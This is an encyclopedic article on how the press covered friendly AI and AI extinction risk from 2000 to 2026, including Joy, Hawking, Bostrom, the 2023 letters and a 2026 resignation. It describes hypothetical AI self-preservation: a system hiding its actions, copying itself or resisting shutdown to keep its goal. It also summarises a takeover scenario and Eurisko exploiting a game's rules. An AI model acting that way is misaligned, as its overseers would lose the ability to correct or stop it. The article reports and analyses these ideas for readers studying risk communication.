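# Press coverage of friendly AI and AI existential risk, and its effect on public and researcher attention

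## Friendly AI, existential risk and how the press can shape attention

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the benefit of humanity, however capable it becomes. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term around 2001, but most researchers now prefer the term AI alignment. Both terms reflect the fear that an advanced AI, built without enough care, could kill everyone or permanently cripple human civilisation. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters have reported on that fear, and on the people trying to reduce the risk, since about 2000.

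The coverage may have made the public more worried, or drawn scientists into a field they would otherwise have ignored. Communication researchers have looked for effects of this kind since the 1960s, in areas including election campaigns and biomedicine, but have had great trouble proving them. Their vocabulary is useful here because it distinguishes several things that the phrase "media influence" covers.

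### Friendly AI and the worry behind it

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introductory article published in May, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. In June, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a more exact and nearly book-length account, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It applies the term to AI systems that are at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and possibly far more advanced. Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe the AI's behaviour as people would observe it, not a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because they would fail in the long run.

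Superintelligence is at the far end of that range. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition does not specify what such an intellect would run on.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt their civilisation. The word "catastrophe" in a headline about AI can refer to an existential catastrophe or to a disaster from which humanity could recover.

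AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. It is similar to friendly AI but not identical, since a system that faithfully helped a terrorist would be aligned with its user but not friendly. Alignment, the newer term, also covers everyday faults of present systems, such as a chatbot flattering people who want an honest answer, so an article about alignment may not be about extinction.

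The core worry is that an AI could do catastrophic harm without being malicious. Yudkowsky discusses an example of the kind that sceptics raise, in which someone asks a very capable AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity on the way. The goal was only slightly wrong, in that it left out what everybody took for granted. The operator of an ordinary machine would notice the trouble and switch it off, but a system that plans ahead can work out that it will never finish the proof if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Almost any goal would then give it a reason to resist correction, for instance by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere, and a more capable system would be more likely to succeed. If so, designers may have to get the goals right before the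 system becomes powerful.

Researchers dispute whether future systems would behave like this. Yudkowsky thought that people recognise the outcome as unfriendly by making a complicated judgement, and he hoped that designers could build an AI that fully understood that judgement. He also wrote that the benefits of success could be as large as the harm from failure, so a journalist who read the document in 2001 could have written a story about either doom or paradise.

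### Agenda-setting, framing and medialization

Agenda-setting is the effect by which heavy coverage of an issue makes people judge it more important. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to outline the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted by topic the campaign news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all the town's political information. The emphasis on each issue in major news items correlated with the voters' emphasis at 0.967, and in minor items at 0.979, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper tabulates only five issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, so these correlations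 seem to rest on very few data points.

A comparison by party is perhaps more persuasive. Voters who leaned towards one candidate had a list of important issues that matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own party in 18 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that they had not absorbed only the news about their own side.

The voters and the press shared a ranking of issues. An issue's place in such a ranking is its salience, which is different from belief. A woman may be convinced that AI could end humanity and still name rents and hospitals when a pollster asks her for the country's biggest problems. Coverage could raise the salience of AI risk without changing beliefs about it, or change those beliefs without affecting its salience.

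A frame is the choice of what a story stresses. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, lists four functions of a frame: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Many frames serve only some of these. Suppose a company releases an AI model that can do a full day's programming without help. The headlines below are also invented, and all of them could be true at once.

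| Frame | Invented headline | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "New AI brings machines we cannot control a step closer, scientists warn" | Loss of human control | Companies that outrun safety research | Reckless | Slow down or stop |
| Present harm | "Junior programmers lose work as firms switch to new AI" | Lost jobs | Employers who want to cut costs | Unfair | Labour law, retraining |
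| Progress | "New AI does a day's programming before lunch" | Slow, expensive software | Too few skilled programmers | Admirable | Adopt it quickly |

Someone who reads only the catastrophe story learns nothing about jobs, and Entman holds that such omissions may guide an audience as much as what the story includes. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about harms AI causes now, starts from the same idea. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of people, but by only 22 per cent when the experimenters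 described it as the certain death of 400 people.

That experiment varied only the wording. The effect of a news frame is harder to isolate, because a reporter who changes the frame usually changes the facts in the story too, and readers bring their own ideas. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, so a count of frightening headlines does not measure how frightened readers were.

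Research on agenda-setting and framing has also moved closer together. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research expanded from studying the prominence of whole issues to studying the prominence of their attributes. This difference could matter a lot for AI, because coverage might make AI a higher public concern while extinction remained a less prominent part of that concern than jobs and fraud.

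The press may affect researchers as well as readers. Medialization is the process by which scientists and their institutions adapt their conduct to the demands of the news media. The German sociologist Peter Weingart discussed three cases of it in *Science and the media* (1998): the release of results to the press before a journal has published them, the role of media prominence in scientific reputation, and what he called the Cassandra syndrome, in which people in some areas of research start talk of catastrophe to catch public attention. The Cassandra of Greek myth was right, and a researcher who raises an alarm to win attention may also be correct about the danger, so evidence about motives does not settle whether AI is an existential risk.

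Rödder, Franzen and Weingart (2012), in *The Sciences' Media Connection*, distinguish activities that scientists stage for public view from a deeper adaptation, in which scientists change what they treat as relevant when they produce knowledge. Adding a sentence about safety to a press release is an example of the first. An AI researcher who gives up computer vision to work on alignment has changed the science, at least a little.

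### A possible loop, and how to test it

Together, these ideas suggest a loop. Suppose an AI company reports that its model tried to prevent its own shutdown during a test. Reporters and editors decide whether to run the story and how to frame it. The best evidence on their choices comes from content analysis, in which researchers systematically code a sample of articles for topics, frames or sources. Press releases, grant records and interviews with journalists can also show who proposed the story and who paid for it. None of this evidence shows how readers interpreted the story.

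The story may then make people more concerned. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read one article or another, so that apart from chance, any difference in their answers comes from the article. These experiments provide the clearest evidence available anywhere in the loop, but they are artificial, since participants read the text on request and often answer questions minutes later. Polls reach people in their ordinary lives and can follow them for years, but polls alone cannot separate the effect of an article from that of everything else that happened in the same month.

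Public concern may then lead politicians to hold hearings and funders to open grant programmes. Researchers can test this using transcripts, funding announcements and interviews with officials, especially where a document records what prompted a decision. Press coverage may also influence these decisions directly, since a minister may react to a front page when public opinion has not changed, and a philanthropist may never have looked at a poll.

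Money and prestige then influence what researchers choose to study. *Distortion, confusion, and impasses* connects medialization with competition for resources, visibility and public attention. Counts of papers and grants can show whether a field grew, but explaining why it grew requires surveys, career histories or a comparison with similar fields that the press ignored. People's accounts of their own motives are also not always reliable.

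Finally, the newcomers publish results, sign open letters and give interviews, which gives reporters new claims to choose from. Scientists may also influence journalists' views. *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research* considers how journalists who depend on scientists can come to adopt the scientists' outlook.

If each round of the loop produces less coverage than the one before, an alarming story fades and leaves the field much as it was. Frames can also limit which ideas get coverage. Entman's example is the American debate before the Gulf War, in which the news offered a choice between immediate war and sanctions with a likely war later. Negotiation was outside this frame, so by the usual standards of journalism it was not newsworthy. Without publicity it won few supporters, and political leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

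Lehmkuhl, Promies and Leidecker-Sandmann (2023), in *Repercussions of media coverage on science?*, doubt that the press influences scientists much. Footballers adjust their gestures because cameras film them constantly. Scientists would adjust in the same way only if many journalists picked out the same findings or experts, which happened only sporadically in the German-French project on which the chapter draws. A general rise in mentions of science would not be enough, since it might only mean that politicians cite science more often. AI risk could be an exception if a few warnings and experts dominate its coverage.

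### Why coverage and concern can rise together

When press coverage of AI's dangers and public worry about AI rise together, the coverage may not have caused the worry. Suppose newspapers publish three times as many articles on the dangers of AI in spring as in the previous autumn, and the share of adults who say they are worried rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The articles may have worried people, but a striking new chatbot released in the winter could have caused both increases, even if nobody read a newspaper. Editors may also have noticed the worry and commissioned articles to suit it, in which case the public influenced the press.

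McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect, but they thought it the most plausible explanation. They argued that voters and journalists could respond independently to the same events only if voters had some other way to observe the campaign. Few voters took part in it or saw a candidate in person, and even their conversations mostly relayed what the media had reported. McCombs and Shaw also doubted that editors had merely matched their audience's interests, arguing that journalists and audiences usually differ sharply about what is news and that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill.

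This is a reasonable defence for 1968, but it holds only in part for AI. Anyone can try a chatbot and form an opinion of it, or see a colleague lose her job to one, and films and social media spread ideas about dangerous machines independently of the press. But nobody has experienced extinction, so people who worry about it will often have got the idea from someone else, and the press is one of several possible sources. The old argument is therefore stronger for existential risk than for AI in general, although even there a chatbot's evident skill might make a half-remembered film plot believable.

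Dates help less than one would hope. If coverage rises a week before concern does, the same event may simply have reached journalists first.

The same problem arises when studying scientists' attention. In *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl (2023) examined 983 research papers from 2014 to 2018 that had each been mentioned by at least 100 online news outlets. They searched PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, for similar papers in the two years before and after each one, and corrected for the database's growth. In 59 per cent of cases there were more similar papers afterwards, which is a real but not huge excess over an even split. The measure is also rough. When the researchers checked the matches for two of the papers by hand, only about half fitted the topic.

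Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot choose between them. Publicity may have drawn scientists to the topic, or journalists and scientists may have judged it important for similar reasons, in which case the research would have grown without the coverage. Lehmkuhl and colleagues go further and argue that empirical social research cannot falsify the medialization thesis, because journalism changes the world while describing it.

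Comparing research papers published before and during a newspaper strike could separate the effect of publicity from that of a paper's importance, because the strike stops the coverage while the science goes on. Such breaks are hard to find for AI risk, since when one newspaper stops, readers and researchers can hear about the same model from many other sources.

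## What the press wrote from 2000 to 2022

### Bill Joy's essay in Wired

In April 2000 the American technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems (Joy, 2000). Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules) could drive humanity to extinction. AI featured mainly as the intelligence of future robots. The magazine warned in the line under the headline that humans might become "an endangered species".

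Joy wrote in the first person about his fear that his own work might help to build humanity's replacement. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Joy described several ways this could end badly. In a passage he quoted at length, people leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy revealed only afterward that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy took another scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robot industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans cannot afford to live.

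Joy worried most about self-replication, because a robot, a microbe or a microscopic machine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone would let a small group cause a disaster with the new technologies, whereas building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information. Neither danger depends on a machine having a slightly wrong goal, which was central to Yudkowsky's account a year later.

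Joy also proposed a different remedy, which he called relinquishment. He argued that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, stop pursuing the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he wanted relinquishment to be supported by inspections and a code of conduct for scientists. He gave almost no space to making the machines themselves safe. He mentioned in passing Moravec's suggestion of laws requiring robots to be "nice", and he listed the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in an endnote.

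Two doubters appear in the essay. The philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that people could not become robots because robots could not be conscious, and the computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Neither remark does much to answer Joy's main fear, because a machine can multiply without being conscious, and people can get used to changes that end badly.

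Joy complained that earlier warnings had received little publicity because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". But in July Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy's own essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed him about it.

### A front-page story about a sceptical meeting

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, held a private meeting at Asilomar in California about the long-term future of the field. John Markoff reported on it that July in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He dated the meeting to 25 February, but AAAI's own page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives 21 and 22 February.

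The full article showed that the researchers were less worried about machines outsmarting people than the headline suggested. They "generally discounted" the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. They were more concerned that criminals would use AI to impersonate people, that machines would destroy jobs, and that robots able to kill without a human operator either existed or soon would. The newspaper also printed the caption "Servant now, master later?" under a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in to recharge.

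Markoff mentioned the intelligence explosion, the idea that smart machines would design still smarter ones, and credited it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. He did not explain why such machines would harm anyone, and he did not mention friendly AI. The article offered only general remedies, suggesting that some research might take place in high-security laboratories and that AI researchers might follow the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and then produced guidelines for genetic engineering.

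Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had organised the meeting, was the most sceptical. He compared the enthusiasm for superintelligent machines to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor, had arrived thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, especially about the collection of personal data.

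In Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a computer scientist who knew several of the participants wrote that the front-page story "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". The post also reports the view of a more worried participant, the AI researcher David McAllester, who had told the blogger that computers could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, described the same meeting as mostly sceptical but also quoted McAllester, who had led its panel on long-term questions, as saying he was not comfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that humanity was safe for fifty years. The *Times* headline therefore exaggerated the group's fear of superintelligence, and the article left out McAllester, the participant best placed to defend that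 fear.

### The singularity on the cover of Time

By 2011 the tone had become more hopeful. Lev Grossman's cover story for Time (2011) ran under the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". It was about the singularity, a supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and transform civilisation beyond recognition.

The article's main source is Kurzweil. He had plotted how much computing power 1,000 dollars would buy, found that it doubled every couple of years, and extended the curve. From this he expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He estimated that by 2045 the world would have created about a billion times as much artificial intelligence as all the human intelligence of 2011. Much of the article is about ageing, including Kurzweil's habit of taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until the singularity.

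Grossman listed annihilation as one of several possible outcomes, along with people merging with the machines, living far longer with their help, or moving their minds into computers. Later he noted that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, wanted to make sure that AI would be "friendly". He did not name Yudkowsky or explain what that would require, and he moved straight on to a joke about the folly of introducing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere. A reader could easily have taken "friendly" to mean good-natured.

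Grossman's scientific sceptic was the biologist Dennis Bray, who argued that living cells can adopt so many states that electronic circuits look crude beside them. Bray's argument is a reason to doubt that computers will match the brain, but it leaves open what would happen if they did. Scientific American's column *In the Year 9595* also emphasised whether machines can have minds. It covered a conference of singularity enthusiasts in New York that October, where the self-awareness of computers was a common theme. On the dangers of technology, Grossman included Kurzweil's reply to people who, like Joy, would ban some technologies. Kurzweil thought a ban would need a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists who might build defences.

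Other outlets treated the cover as a sign that the subject had become respectable. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity so far. It recalled that *GQ*, a men's magazine, had announced its own story on the subject in December 2009 with the words "Now Things Get Really Freaky". Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* called Grossman "pretty respectful" towards the believers.

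The story also changed as others retold it. Grossman's article had produced a headline about immortality, but The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* summarised it with the warning that "our species may become obsolete by 2045". The warning had some basis, since Grossman had written that, by Kurzweil's calculations, the end of civilisation as people know it was about 35 years away.

### Hawking, Musk and the books behind the warnings

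On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Stephen Hawking, the most prominent of the writers, was joined by two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written a standard AI textbook. They used a new film starring Johnny Depp to introduce the subject. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

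They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and repeated Good's point that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. Such technology, they wrote, might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They said that much depends on who controls AI in the near future, but that later it may not be controllable at all. They called for more research and named four non-profit institutes already doing it, including Yudkowsky's, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but did not describe the institutes' work. They quoted no sceptic, which is normal in an opinion article.

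The newspaper named only one of the four in the headline, which began "Stephen Hawking:", and ran a picture of him. The small print under the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists". Within days, *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014), a post on the blog *Neatorama*, presented the piece as Hawking's own and portrayed its call for research as terror. The post left out Russell, the only one of the four whose field was AI.

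The *Huffington Post* also published the four scientists' argument, under the title *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. This title kept the allusion to the film but at least named the problem the scientists saw, complacency. A writer for HackerNoon later quoted this version's best-known image, that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on.

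Two books made the case at greater length. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013. Its title echoes Good's remark about the last invention people need ever make. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, became a *New York Times* best-seller. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as important. Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it.

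AI researchers were less receptive. Many of those Khatchadourian consulted found Bostrom's basic views implausible or thought they distracted from more immediate problems. One leading researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian also observed that the dispute had taken place on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals, so both sides were caricatured and headlines promised either doom or a reprieve from it.

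Joy began the period with a warning, and Grossman included annihilation among his possibilities, so the coverage did not simply move from optimism to fear. Later warnings came from different people and could be shorter. Joy needed many pages to persuade readers that a computer designer should be afraid of computers. Once Hawking and Musk were giving warnings, a journalist could make a story out of a single sentence and a famous name, though neither man was an AI researcher.

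### The same claim in a news item and a profile

In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about a new version of the software he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC reported this in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. On 23 November 2015 the *New Yorker* published Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which discussed much the same claim at far greater length.

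| | BBC | Khatchadourian |
|---|---|---|
| Main speaker | Hawking | Bostrom, with at least ten AI researchers |
| Why AI might end humanity | It redesigns itself ever faster, and slowly evolving humans cannot compete | Similar, but also: many goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off |
| When | In the next few decades, according to one AI developer | An even chance of human-level AI by 2050, according to the median answer in Bostrom's poll of researchers |
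| Remedy | None | Work on control before the machine exists; nobody has a full solution |
| Grounds for doubt | Confidence that people will stay in charge for a good while | AI is too distant; the fear is really a religion; nearer problems matter more |

The BBC item quotes three sentences, 43 words in total, of Hawking's case for the danger. In them he says that the machine would improve itself and that humans "would be superseded", but he doesn't explain why a superior machine would harm people. That needs explaining because a machine can surpass people without harming them, as chess programs do.

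Khatchadourian used an example from 1981 to show how a harmless goal can lead to ruthless behavior. A program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches, then won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant to be sacrificed. Its human opponents insisted on new rules, but it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was not superintelligent, and it was only pursuing its goal; nobody had told it to be ruthless. Bostrom argues, much as Yudkowsky does with the Riemann hypothesis, that a vastly more capable system with an equally harmless goal might treat people with as little regard as people have for ants.

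The profile also gives Bostrom's reason for not waiting until the danger is obvious. He argued that the brains of a scientific genius and a very dull person are almost identical, so the step from one level to the other may be small for a machine too. Engineers might work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, see nothing alarming, and yet be only one step from a machine far beyond human ability. He feared that working out how to control such a machine would take longer than building it. The short item leaves this argument out, so its readers have no particular reason to think that anyone should act now.

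The BBC also covered the disagreement poorly. For a calmer view, it quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that humans would remain in charge "for a decently long time". But Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and accepted that it could conceivably destroy humanity. The BBC gave no argument for his bet on a good outcome. It then quoted Musk's remark that AI was "our biggest existential threat", without his reasons.

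Khatchadourian reported the sceptics' arguments in enough detail for readers to weigh them. Oren Etzioni, the head of a research institute in Seattle, accepted that the field would one day face deep questions, but he thought that most of the dispute was about timing and asked to see the evidence. Russell replied with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a former student of Einstein's, read the remark in the newspaper, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This case shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they usually are. Khatchadourian also reminded readers that AI had a long record of unfulfilled promises.

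He found a newer example in AI itself. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would be at least twenty years before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Experts disagreed about whether the system had done what Poggio described. Poggio said that it merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

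The long form also had drawbacks. The magazine put "doomsday" in the title, though according to the text Bostrom never thought doomsday was imminent and studied risk much as an insurer would. Readers also learned about his vegetable smoothies, his nicotine gum and the ankle band with contact details for the company that would freeze his body after death. These details make the profile readable but also make it easy to attribute his views to his personality. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, did something similar when he told Khatchadourian that the whole dispute was really about religion. Khatchadourian explained the control problem, the difficulty of making a superintelligent machine do what people want, but never used the term friendly AI. He referred to Yudkowsky only as the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute.

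Short items are also easier to repeat. When Imperial College London publicised a reply to Hawking by its AI researcher Murray Shanahan, it reused several of the BBC's sentences nearly word for word and added a picture of Hawking and a robot. In an article for The Conversation, the computer scientist David Dowe credited Hawking with reviving the debate.

### Terminators and other film machines

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network turns on humanity and hunts down the survivors with humanoid robots. Writers referred to the films from the beginning of the period. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, introduced Joy's essay with the question "Star Trek or Terminator?" People who worked on the problem used the films too. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as its first examples of AI that is not friendly.

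Writers who mention *The Terminator* quickly convey the sort of outcome they have in mind, but they also suggest hatred and a metal body, neither of which the argument about misdirected goals needs. For example, Markoff (2015) meant to reassure readers in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, an article about a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. He described Musk, Hawking and Gates as alarmed by the possible emergence of self-aware machines "out to do harm to the human race". Hawking had instead told the BBC that AI might redesign itself and leave humans unable to compete. If robots still move clumsily, that is a good reason not to expect an army of them soon, but it is weak evidence about software that could act through computer networks and the people who use them.

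Khatchadourian used films more carefully. He mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the computer in *WarGames* because the heroes of both films stop the machine in time. Bostrom doubts that people could do this with a real superintelligence. He dislikes science fiction, although his wife teases him about "the Terminator and the robot army".

Yudkowsky gave his own views in *Scientific American*, in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan titled *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. When Horgan asked for his favourite film about AI, Yudkowsky replied that AI in film was "universally awful" and that *Ex Machina* came closest to being an exception. Markoff had chosen *Ex Machina* as one of two films to illustrate the machines that readers did not yet need to fear.

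## What the press wrote from 2023 to 2026

### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within six months, leading AI researchers were warning in newspapers that AI could threaten humanity, as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had done earlier.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter. The letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so reporters could choose which danger to emphasise.

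On 29 March *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not signed the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. The magazine's 2011 cover story on the singularity had mentioned his institute but not him. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He also gave the reason that the BBC had left out in 2014, which was that an AI indifferent to people might have another use for the atoms in their bodies. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. People laughed at a White House briefing the next day when a Fox News correspondent read out his prediction that everyone would die.

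Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI. On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that the "godfather of A.I." had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. His more immediate worries were fake images and lost jobs. On Twitter, Hinton disputed the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

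On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was too short to explain how AI might cause extinction or what to do about it, and the signatories may well have disagreed about both. But their signatures made it much harder to claim that only outsiders took the possibility seriously.

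Some critics blamed the press. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* attacked an opinion article in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris wrote that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". It complained that such writers offered neither evidence nor nuance. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objected to "fatalistic headlines" and to the lack of in-depth reporting on the movements behind them. In June an editorial in *Nature* argued for the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of a future doomsday drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

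### A scenario and a book in 2025

The next wave of coverage was smaller, and most of it was about two publications. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with four co-writers. It tells the story, in dated instalments, of a fictional company whose AI systems take over designing better AI. It has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it races a Chinese rival, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone with biological weapons.

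The *New York Times* covered the scenario *AI 2027* on the day it appeared and quoted the head of an AI research institute who thought it lacked scientific evidence. *The New Yorker* compared it with an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. The story form let journalists show how one step might lead to the next, which the short news items of 2014 had not done. It also made the forecast look more exact than it was. Some of the scenario's writers expected events to take longer than the title suggests.

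In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI through training rather than designing it part by part, so nobody chooses its goals or can reliably find out what they are. The rest of their case is Yudkowsky's older argument about goals that are slightly wrong. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

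Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. *The Atlantic* ran Adam Becker's hostile review under a headline about "useful idiots", and *New Scientist* ran a headline saying that AI was not going to kill everyone. All four publications are broadly liberal or non-partisan, so politics explains little of the disagreement.

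The most useful criticism was perhaps Clara Collier's in *Asterisk*, a magazine whose readers tend to take AI risk seriously. Unlike the comparison with Scientology, it gives readers a reason to doubt the argument. Collier complained that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. If AI improves gradually, people may get several chances to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, which would make the certainty in the title hard to justify.

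The book sold well, but Soares did not think it had changed the public conversation. "The message never broke containment until now," he told the *Wall Street Journal* a year later.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the thread on X in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express their fear in private. If he is right, journalists who quoted those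 people understated the alarm inside the companies.

Coxon's claim was about private conversations, so outsiders could not easily check it, but within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that current models were not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentioned the lack of a plan in its summary the next morning. Many later reports included the 10 per cent estimate but left out his other two statements.

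Coxon made the same distinction between present and future systems when CNN interviewed him on the day he resigned. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told Anderson Cooper, but he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his shares vested. He made a milder charge against the company than he had in his thread, saying that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor but expected the pressure to cut corners to grow.

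*Time* counted 153 million views of his posts in 36 hours. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* feature that the Hindustan Times republished, reported that the warning had reached a school hockey match, where two parents asked a congressman what was going on, and a Bible study group in Miami. Views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books that Wednesday than he usually sold in a week.

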